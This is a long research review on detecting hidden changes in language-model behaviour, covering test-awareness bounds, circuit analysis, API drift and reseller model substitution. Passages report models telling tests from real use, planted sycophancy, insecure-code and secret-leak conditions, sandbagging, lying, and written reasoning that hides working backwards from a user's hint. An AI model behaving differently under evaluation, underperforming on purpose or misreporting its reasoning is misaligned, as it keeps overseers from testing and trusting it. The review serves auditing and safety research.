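Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and a harmful reply counts as 1 and any other reply as 0. If the only clue in a prompt identifies the setting correctly 60% of the time, I(Z; R) is about 0.02, and the rates of harmful replies can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points. If it is always right, the formula gives 118 points, which rules nothing out because two rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

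The bound also assumes that the same action is equally harmful in both settings. A program that always deletes a file may do no damage on a test computer and a lot on a real one. The difference in harm is then large even if the program has no information about where it is running. The assumption is not needed when comparing behaviour rather than consequences.

The limit is reassuring only if models can barely tell tests from real use, and the evidence suggests that they often can. Santos-Grueiro cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which language models distinguished the two well above chance, even without explicit markers, and another study that found this ability increasing with model size. Both studies predate the current models. However, a model that recognised every test but did not change its behaviour in response would still satisfy the invariance relation.

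### Training a model to ignore the setting

Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove this kind of conditional behaviour by training the model against a small classifier that predicts, from the model's last layer, which condition applies. The model learns to do its task while making the classifier fail, and a setting called α controls the weight of this second goal.

The experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three planted conditions, which made it agree with a user's false belief, write insecure code, or reveal a memorised secret. Without the extra training, the model showed the unwanted behaviour in all three cases. The false agreement disappeared when α reached about 0.06 and the leak when it reached about 0.5, and at those values the classifier could no longer identify the condition. The insecure code disappeared only at about 0.75, where the classifier could still identify the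 condition above chance.

In the third result, the model apparently still represented the condition but no longer acted on it. A tester would therefore conclude that the border was still there if they measured only the activations, but not if they measured only behaviour. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that even where the classifier failed, the information might remain in a form it couldn't detect.

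The drops from 100% to 0% also make the behavioural results look broader than they are. For the false belief, the training data was two short texts, each repeated 60 times, and the test prompt came from one of them. The test shows that the method can change a particular trained response, not that the model would stop agreeing with false beliefs in general. For the insecure code, the confirming runs reportedly used α values from 0.4 to 0.6, which doesn't include 0.75. Early attempts to apply the method to sandbagging produced no clear effect.

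### Conditions that nobody planted

The detection rates for planted conditions would be most useful if they also applied to conditions that arise in ordinary training, but those could be easier or harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about when to underperform. A model without such training might have to work this out in its written reasoning, as Mistral Large did, which would make it easier to catch. But it might also resist attempts to restore its performance, which password-locked models don't do.

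Methods often fail to carry over even from one planted condition to another. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes training models to report whether they had just lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds. The detection method in *Reference-Grafting* carried over to new datasets but not to models that hid their abilities by a different mechanism. There is little reason to assume that a detector trained on one planted condition would catch a natural one if it misses other planted ones.

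Direct evidence about hidden conditions that arise naturally is scarce. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no overt signs of sandbagging in its recent tests of real models. The models may not have been sandbagging, or the signs may have been too subtle to notice. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because, in the auditing game, a team that knew some of its five models might be underperforming still misjudged most of them.

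Planted conditions are also unusually easy to verify, because researchers choose ones that change the output. Taylor and colleagues required each underperforming model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task. A model that switched between two correct procedures would fail that requirement. Studying such switches requires a different kind of test model, such as a network trained with two known procedures that give the same answer.

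## Comparing broken relations with what happens inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for a change of procedure by comparing the circuits the model uses for different inputs. They find these circuits mainly through activation patching.

### Activation patching

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a shared stream of numbers that later layers take as input. Researchers treat the model as a graph, with an edge wherever one component uses another's output. The graph for Pythia-410m, a small research model, has 80,581 edges.

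Activation patching takes three runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain head matters for 38 + 47.

1. The researcher runs the model on 38 + 47 and saves the output of every component.
2. The researcher runs it on a different sum, such as 52 + 16.
3. The researcher runs 52 + 16 again but replaces the head's output with the one saved from the first run. The later layers then calculate as usual.

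If patching the head from 38 + 47 into 52 + 16 raises the probability of "85" from 1% to 31%, the head carries information that helps produce that answer. Patching in the opposite direction shows whether the model needs the head to get 85.

A method called ACDC automates the search for a whole circuit. It starts with every edge and goes through them one by one, feeding each edge the value from the other input. It drops the edge for good if

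KL(p ‖ p₋ₑ) < τ

Here p is the full model's distribution over possible next tokens, p₋ₑ is the distribution after removing edge e and all the edges dropped so far, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less exactly. The circuit also depends on which second input is chosen. Networks often have redundant paths, so when a researcher disables one head, another may compensate and make the first look unimportant.

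### Addition in Gemma-2-2b

Sun and colleagues defined algorithmic phase transitions and looked for them in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They sorted addition problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and patched each attention head using 1,000 pairs of sums per class. They expected three groups based on the model's accuracy: numbers of equal length, sums with a one-digit number, and everything else. The important heads differed between these groups. They were mostly in layers 14 to 17 for numbers of equal length, but spread throughout the model for the third group.

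The circuit for adding two one-digit numbers was unlike all the others, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the model retrieves these sums from memory. That would match the hypothetical adding model that looks up short sums. But they patched only attention heads, because they assumed that MLP blocks are mainly responsible for retrieving facts. If that assumption is right, most of the retrieval would take place in the MLP blocks, which they did not patch.

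Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, extended the comparison to all of the model's edges, of which there are more than 79,000. Instead of deciding whether an edge belongs to the circuit, Sun gave it a score:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

L is a measure of performance, so c(e) is the average change in L when edge e stops working. Each of the 64 classes has its own list of these scores. Sun counted two classes as equivalent if the rank correlation between their lists was at least α. A correlation of 1 means both lists put the edges in the same order.

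With α = 0.6, the classes formed roughly five families: numbers of equal length, numbers that differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a one-digit second number. The count depends heavily on α, going from one family at 0.4 to a separate family for each of the 64 classes as α approaches 1. About 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so a slightly higher α would give many more than five. The order in which the groups separate is more informative than their number. Sums with a longer first number split from those with a longer second number early, between 0.5 and 0.53.

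Swapping two numbers of different lengths therefore usually moves a sum from one family to another. Sun tested 1,000 problems per class. In some cases, accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between a class and its mirror image, such as a long number plus a short one and the reverse. The model generally did better when the longer number came first. Earlier tests that swapped numbers in addition measured only behaviour, so this is the first case here where a broken relation and a difference in circuits occur together.

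Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition. This is a reasonable description of its behaviour, but the circuits could differ even if the method is the same. Digits in the same column are further apart in the text when the second number is longer, so a single column-by-column procedure might need different heads to find them. The correlation also compares which edges matter, without testing whether the circuit for one family could do another family's sums.

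### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and found that circuits can look different but work the same way. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model sees five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and then has to produce the target. They used the same task with words from four bands of frequency in the training data and with a mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

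Circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their combined edges, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band, extracted from new samples of words, overlapped by only 1 to 3 percentage points more. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from the extraction, and the overlap figures alone are not enough to conclude that models copy rare and common words in different ways.

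To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers started from the edges that all five sets had in common and added the edges found for only one band. They then compared how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

transfer = average gain on the other sets ÷ gain on the band itself

Transfer is the gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the band in which the edges supposedly specialise, so a value of 1 means that they help equally everywhere. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band itself and 73.3 points on the others, for a transfer of 0.97. Transfer ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models, and from 0.94 to 0.99 in a smaller test in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are".

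In another test, the researchers took a model's internal state while it was copying a word from one band and inserted it into a run with words from another. All but the smallest model then produced the first run's target at least 94% of the time, and using the same band for both runs made almost no difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore treat two inputs as involving the same mechanism if parts and internal states from one also work for the other.

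To check that their test did not always report the same mechanism, the researchers also built networks with two known mechanisms. A single token at the start of the prompt determined whether the network should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten small networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling a group of attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, and disabling a group of MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers established this before they looked for circuits.

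In those six networks, circuits for different routes shared 21% of their combined edges, while repeated extractions of the same route shared 79%. Transfer between routes averaged −0.06, so edges specific to one route did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a real switch, at least when the two routes use clearly separate parts of a small network. Procedures in a large model may overlap much more. The two rules also gave different answers, so a tester could have noticed the switch from the outputs alone.

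### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) reach a different conclusion from a similar test in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying sentence structure, complexity or subject. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one box. They then found a circuit for each version in up to three models and tried it on the other versions.

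They measure how well a circuit C reproduces the full model G with

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a score of 0 is no better than having no circuit. A circuit fails to transfer if it scores lower than the other version's own circuit by more than chance would explain.

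| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but this does not show that the other 93 all used different mechanisms. As Rai and colleagues point out, one-way transfer may mean that one version's mechanism contains the other's. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked for the other version are much better evidence of different mechanisms, and none of them involved addition.

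The box task also shows why a border can be hard to find. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But the overlap between circuits fell steadily with distance, from 60–76% for neighbouring positions to 41% for the first and eighth. The model may handle the two ends of the list differently without switching at any particular point.

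The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were, whereas Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the problem, which is more likely to require different processing. They also judged their results by different standards. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rare words, while circuits for rare words reached 92.1% on common ones. Rai and colleagues might have counted this difference as one-way transfer, but Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

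Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test questions but not for variation between extractions. This omission probably matters little, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from repeated extractions for the same band worked almost equally well on each other's data, even when they shared few edges.

A circuit that works on a whole dataset can also hide a switch between mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box questions in equal parts, they found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit contained parts of both, but this could not be inferred from its high scores.

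To separate such mixtures, they used a program to group individual questions by which edges mattered for each one, without labeling the questions by version. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the program largely put the two versions into different groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. This method could help a tester who doesn't know where to look for a border, but probably only if the procedures differ a lot.

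### Shared parts that respond differently

A model can also give inconsistent answers while using the same components. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task, such as a request for the capital of Japan, with prompts that give examples of it, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When Llama 3.1 8B had to name the opposites of words, its accuracy on the same words could differ by a factor of four between prompts.

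Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For both kinds of question about capitals, one such head produces words like "cities" and "towns". Across 17 tasks, the two prompt styles shared an average of 73% of these heads, counting only prompts that led to correct answers. Inserting the heads' average output from either style into a prompt with no description of the task raised accuracy by a similar amount, while output from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. Yang and colleagues therefore treat heads as a shared mechanism if they appear under both styles and their outputs are interchangeable.

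The heads were usually less active when the model answered incorrectly, and amplifying their output corrected some of the errors. A broken relation between two wordings can therefore come from a weak signal in a shared component. In other cases, a second task competed with the first. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". The Hwasong-6 example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. Such prompts activated the country-naming heads more strongly and the producer-naming heads less strongly.

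The shared heads account for only part of performance, between 10% and 90% depending on the task. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work on another kind of task signal, which comes from mostly different heads when the prompt uses instructions than when it uses examples. Two prompts can therefore share a mechanism in one part of the model but not in another.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mixture in models that grade text. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers may not contradict each other, since someone could consistently consider a 3 not similar enough. A tester would have to decide which ratings correspond to "Yes" before calling the pair of answers a violation.

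The researchers found one circuit for ratings and another for yes-or-no answers, and named the edges the two circuits share the "Latent Evaluator". In one test of Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the yes-or-no circuit. They propose that the shared part forms a judgement and that separate final stages turn it into a rating or a yes-or-no answer.

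To test this, they saved the evaluator's activations during a prompt that led to a rating of 5 and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally get a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed at least 99% of the verdicts on four of five tasks and 66% on the fifth, which used Yelp reviews. But in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and task, it reversed fewer than half of the verdicts.

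Feldhus and colleagues mainly blame the final stages for these failures. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might depend on the format, in which case the judgement would not be fully shared. The evidence that the formats share a judgement but have separate final stages is therefore strong for Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker for the other four models. Whether this counts as one procedure or two is a matter of definition, but the distinction matters to developers. If only the final stage is faulty, they could fix it without changing how the model judges.

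### A count that depends on the wording

A simple counting task provides the closest match between a break in the outputs and an event inside a model. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-3B returned 14, but it returned 10 when commas separated the words.

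Adding one apple to the list should raise the count by 1, but the model answered 14 for 10, 11 and 12 apples. To find where the 14 came from, Venkatesh translated the model's intermediate state into an answer after each step. With 10, 11 or 12 apples, the leading number was 10 just before the MLP block in layer 26, which changed it to 14. With 7 or 9 apples, the block did not produce a 14. A sweep would therefore show a sudden change at ten apples, where the block's behaviour also changes.

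Venkatesh also worded the question for ten apples in five ways.

| Wording | Leading number before the block | Leading number after the block | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Before the block, the leading number was 10 for both the original and the "how many" wording, but the block produced 14 only for the original. Something else in the state that reaches the block must differ, so Venkatesh places the trigger in earlier layers. Examining only the block would show where the wrong number appears but not why the wording matters.

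The block is also only part of the cause. Disabling it moved the model towards the right answer, but with ten apples the model still answered 14 under one method of disabling it and 11 under another. Venkatesh used one prompt per condition, so other lists might behave differently. Because the block runs on every input, one could also describe its behaviour as a strong learned response within a single procedure. Venkatesh treats two cases as sharing a mechanism if the same block writes the wrong number in both, which is a narrower standard than whether a whole circuit transfers.

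Venkatesh argues that the model knew the correct count all along, because a simple probe could predict it from the model's activations in every layer after the first processing step. This part of the argument is weaker because each additional apple makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe might have detected the prompt's length instead of a count that the model could use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

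### Why written reasoning is not enough

Reading a model's explanation is easier than finding its circuits, but the explanation may not match the calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model, added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

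This is also a problem for the idea that each input belongs to one regime. If a model combines two paths to compute a single sum, a longer sum might change how much each path contributes without a clear switch from one to the other. Rai and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models do arithmetic with many small rules of thumb instead of one algorithm, which would make gradual changes even more likely.

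The Anthropic researchers also asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down. The model had no reliable way to calculate that cosine. When the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the result 4. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. Because a user's guess should not change a cosine, a metamorphic test could detect the hint's influence, but it could not show that the model had worked backwards.

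Written reasoning may also become less available as a check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Internal changes without a break in the outputs

A model's internals and its behaviour can change at different points. The clearest examples come from training, and the review by Barez and colleagues covers internal precursors of sudden changes as a separate topic. In a 2023 experiment, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock. For a long time it got the training examples right and new ones wrong, then suddenly began to get the new ones right too. The general method had been developing gradually inside the network before the jump, so someone who watched only the accuracy would have dated the change too late.

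Something similar can happen in a trained model from one input to the next. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their models' answers settled later in the network for rare words than for common ones, typically after 78–90% of the layers rather than 61–72%. This difference hardly affected the outputs of the four larger models, whose accuracy was above 92% in every word-frequency band. An invariance test would therefore miss this consistent internal difference, though it is not necessarily a change of procedure.

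A relation can also break without any new component taking over. The weakly activated heads that Yang and colleagues describe can turn a right answer into a wrong one this way. Refusals near an internal threshold may work the same way.

### How much a broken relation changes the odds

A broken relation makes a change of procedure more likely by a factor that statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

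odds after the failure = odds before × (failure rate for crossing pairs ÷ failure rate for other pairs)

In the illustrative example used earlier, the relation fails for 60% of pairs that cross a border and 18% of other pairs, a ratio of about 3.3. A failure therefore raises the probability that a pair crosses a border from 5% to about 15%. A relation that each procedure satisfies on its own should rarely fail within a regime. If it failed for 2% of the other pairs instead of 18%, a failure would raise the probability to about 61%.

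The starting probability depends on how "a different procedure" is defined. In the study by Rai and colleagues, neither circuit transferred in 5% of pairs, but at least one failed to transfer in 68%. With a likelihood ratio of 3.3, a broken relation would raise the first figure to 15% and the second to 88%. These numbers don't apply to an ordinary test set, because the researchers designed the versions to differ and the ratio would change with the definition. But they show that the same failure can be weak or strong evidence depending on that definition.

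The main obstacle is that the likelihood ratio for real models is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to test a relation and compare circuits on the same pairs of inputs, including pairs for which the relation holds. The studies above each did only part of this. Sun compared accuracy and circuits for whole classes of sums, but not for individual pairs. Venkatesh followed individual prompts, but only a few. Rai et al. and Bayat Makou et al. tested many circuits, but did not examine whether a failed transfer predicts a broken relation.

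Gemma-2-2b would be a good first model to test. Researchers could take several hundred sums of a two-digit and an eight-digit number and run each in both orders. As a control, they could swap numbers of equal length in sums of similar difficulty. They would extract the circuit for each order several times and test whether it works on the other order. For each pair of runs, they could also insert internal states from one run into the other, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. If the insertions failed much more often for pairs that break the relation than for equally difficult pairs that satisfy it, a broken relation would be good evidence that the model had changed procedure. If they failed equally often in both groups, a broken relation would be evidence only of an error.

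A second experiment could use the networks with two known routes, but with prompts in which the word to copy matches the one in the memorised table, so that the correct output is the same under both instructions. Disabling the attention heads or the MLP blocks would show whether the network still used separate routes. The researchers could then damage one route in small, increasing steps and measure how often the relation fails when the network is known to have switched routes.

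## Hidden changes in deployed systems

Most people use language models through an app or an API, which lets software send requests to a company's servers. They can't compare circuits, and the company can change the system without telling them. If the answers change, the company may have updated the model or its instructions, the request may have gone to another model or a faulty server, or something in the request, such as sensitive content, may have altered the behaviour of an unchanged model. An update starts a new regime on a certain date, while sensitive content divides the inputs into regimes. Misrouting need not follow either pattern, because two identical requests sent a minute apart can reach different servers.

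### Why identical prompts get different answers

To recognise any of these changes, a tester has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the token with the highest score, partly because computers round their results. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of such sums. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

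Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use these near-ties to detect changes. A model with temperature T chooses token i, which has the score zᵢ, with probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model gives its two best tokens scores of 5.000 and 5.001. At a temperature of 1, each has a probability of about 50%. At a temperature of 0.001, the probabilities are 27% and 73%. If an update swaps the two scores, the probabilities at the low temperature swap too, while those at a temperature of 1 barely change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches 0, small changes become extremely easy to detect from a prompt whose best tokens are exactly tied, but almost impossible from a prompt with a single best token.

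To find such prompts, they send random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those whose answers differ. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tested. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, and estimate that it costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only the text of the answers.

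If a prompt gets one answer 73% of the time and another 27% of the time, two runs will disagree 39% of the time even when the system hasn't changed. The tester can estimate this baseline disagreement through repeated runs, as in statistical metamorphic testing. The tester should spread the runs over different hours, because a quick burst of requests might all reach the same server.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

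Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They asked each version to think step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17,077, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. OpenAI offered the two versions of each model separately, so the cause was certainly an update, but there was disagreement about what the update had changed.

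Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their usual guess had changed.

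A directional relation would have revealed this. The product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is never prime, so a tester can multiply 113 by 151 to get 17,063 and pair it with the nearby prime 17,077. The model's answer should change from "composite" for 17,063 to "prime" for 17,077.

| How the model answers | 17,077 | 17,063 | Accuracy on primes | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "prime" | Prime | Prime | 100% | Fails |
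| Always says "composite" | Composite | Composite | 0% | Fails |
| Checks the divisors correctly | Prime | Composite | 100% | Holds |

With pairs like these, the violation rate would have been close to 100% in both months. That would have shown that neither version could tell the numbers apart, but it would not have revealed the update. To detect the update, the tester would also have had to record the answers, which changed from "prime" for both numbers to "composite" for both.

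Chen and colleagues later added 500 randomly drawn composites, and on the larger set GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If its results on the primes were the same as before, the March version got about 70% of the composites right. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, because they had left out all composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of those between 1,000 and 20,000. The March version may have recognised numbers with small factors and guessed "prime" for the rest. With random composites and independent errors, the relation would have failed for roughly 31% of pairs in March and 98% in June. So the June version did get worse at something, at least with this prompt.

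It is unclear whether the model lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mainly from its initial training, from its behaviour, which companies often adjust with cheaper training afterwards. The June version did not follow the request to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4. This suggests a change of procedure, but the March version often listed steps without carrying them out. For 19,997, it listed the primes it needed to check and then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any division. The model may have been guessing in both months and writing more in March.

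Scoring code raised a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the marks, the success rate rose from 50% to 70% over the same period. The code had improved, but software that ran the replies directly would still have broken. On visual puzzles, more than 90% of the answers were identical in both months, so a company that monitored only those puzzles could easily have missed the update.

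An update can also change a deployed system without changing the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. System prompts are the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

### Misrouted requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic later increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

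Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. This also makes the fault harder to detect by testing within a single conversation. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, 100 separate requests have a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request. If a conversation always stays on one server, there is only a 0.8% chance that 100 messages in it are affected, in which case all of them are.

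Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other came from a fast method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 had hidden this second fault. Anthropic had added it because its servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0, when parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens highest.

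Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the results were noisy. Suppose misrouting lowers the success rate on a test from 80% to 50%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls to 79.8%, and at 16% it falls only to 75.2%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the result by up to about 2.5 points either way. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic says it will now run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

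Comparing platforms might have helped reveal the problem, because the same model should behave the same way wherever it runs. This is an invariance relation between servers instead of inputs. Misrouting peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service, but at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and below 0.0004% on Google's. A tester who sent the same prompts to all three would have had a nearly unaffected system for comparison.

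### Testing which model an API serves

Some companies resell access to other companies' models and have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested three resellers in depth. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers, and another three deviated substantially from the official model.

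The standard way to check an endpoint comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. If P is the trusted model, Q is the endpoint and k is the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, the difference is

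D = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

Suppose the trusted model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20% of the time, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. If k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the three averages are 0.68, 0.5 and 0.5, so D is 0.18. For longer texts, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. To check whether D could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much.

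The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) when it used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. The differences included hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was much less likely to detect a slight reduction in precision. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

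Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Quantization or different settings for choosing tokens can also change the answers, so this result doesn't show that the provider had substituted another model.

Honest providers' settings also vary, and allowing for this makes hidden changes harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) considered a provider that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, and required each test to accept a range of legitimate temperatures, system prompts and other settings. With 200 requests, both the 2024 test and a 2025 test that ranks each answer among reference answers had zero power to detect the substitution.

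Their own method relies on the fact that most legitimate settings affect all the answers, while partial substitution affects only some. For each answer, they calculate how surprising its tokens are to the claimed model:

z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ is the average surprise the model would expect, and σₜ² is the variance. They choose the temperature that brings the average z closest to 0, then count the answers with z above 3. An alarm goes off when the count out of 200 answers exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 5 to 8 depending on the model and settings.

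On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 10% substitution, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. But in one case, when an older version of the claimed model wrote long answers, power stayed at 7% or lower even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The same older model was easy to detect at that substitution rate when a different provider served it. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models.

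Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only a trusted endpoint. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because different models tend to choose different options. With five such prompts, sent 50 times each, their test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of four claimed models and cost less than five cents per run. In this experiment, any wrong model replaced the claimed one completely.

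The same answers can be used to estimate how often a service switches models. If the claimed model picks 7 in 60% of cases, the substitute picks it in 20%, and the service picks it in 52%, then about a fifth of the requests went to the substitute. In simulations of an even mixture, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. The estimate is also useful when a service discloses its routing. For example, if a reseller states that it uses a named fallback model during busy periods, a tester can check how often it does so.

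However, harmless changes to settings caused many alarms. When the researchers kept DeepSeek's model but added an instruction, such as "answer in lower case", the test rejected it at least 99% of the time. A reseller could also evade the test by recognising its prompts and sending only those to the right model.

*AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses, which may work better for agents than comparing text. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines model substitution partway through a conversation and warns that resellers could hide it by leaving the claimed model's earlier text in the history. A test that starts a new conversation each time to keep results independent would miss a switch that happens only later in a conversation.

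### Less secure code after political words

Researchers can rule out updates and misrouting by running a model themselves. The security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the company combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt. The versions named different clients and places, which should not have affected the code. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, for 250 answers per version.

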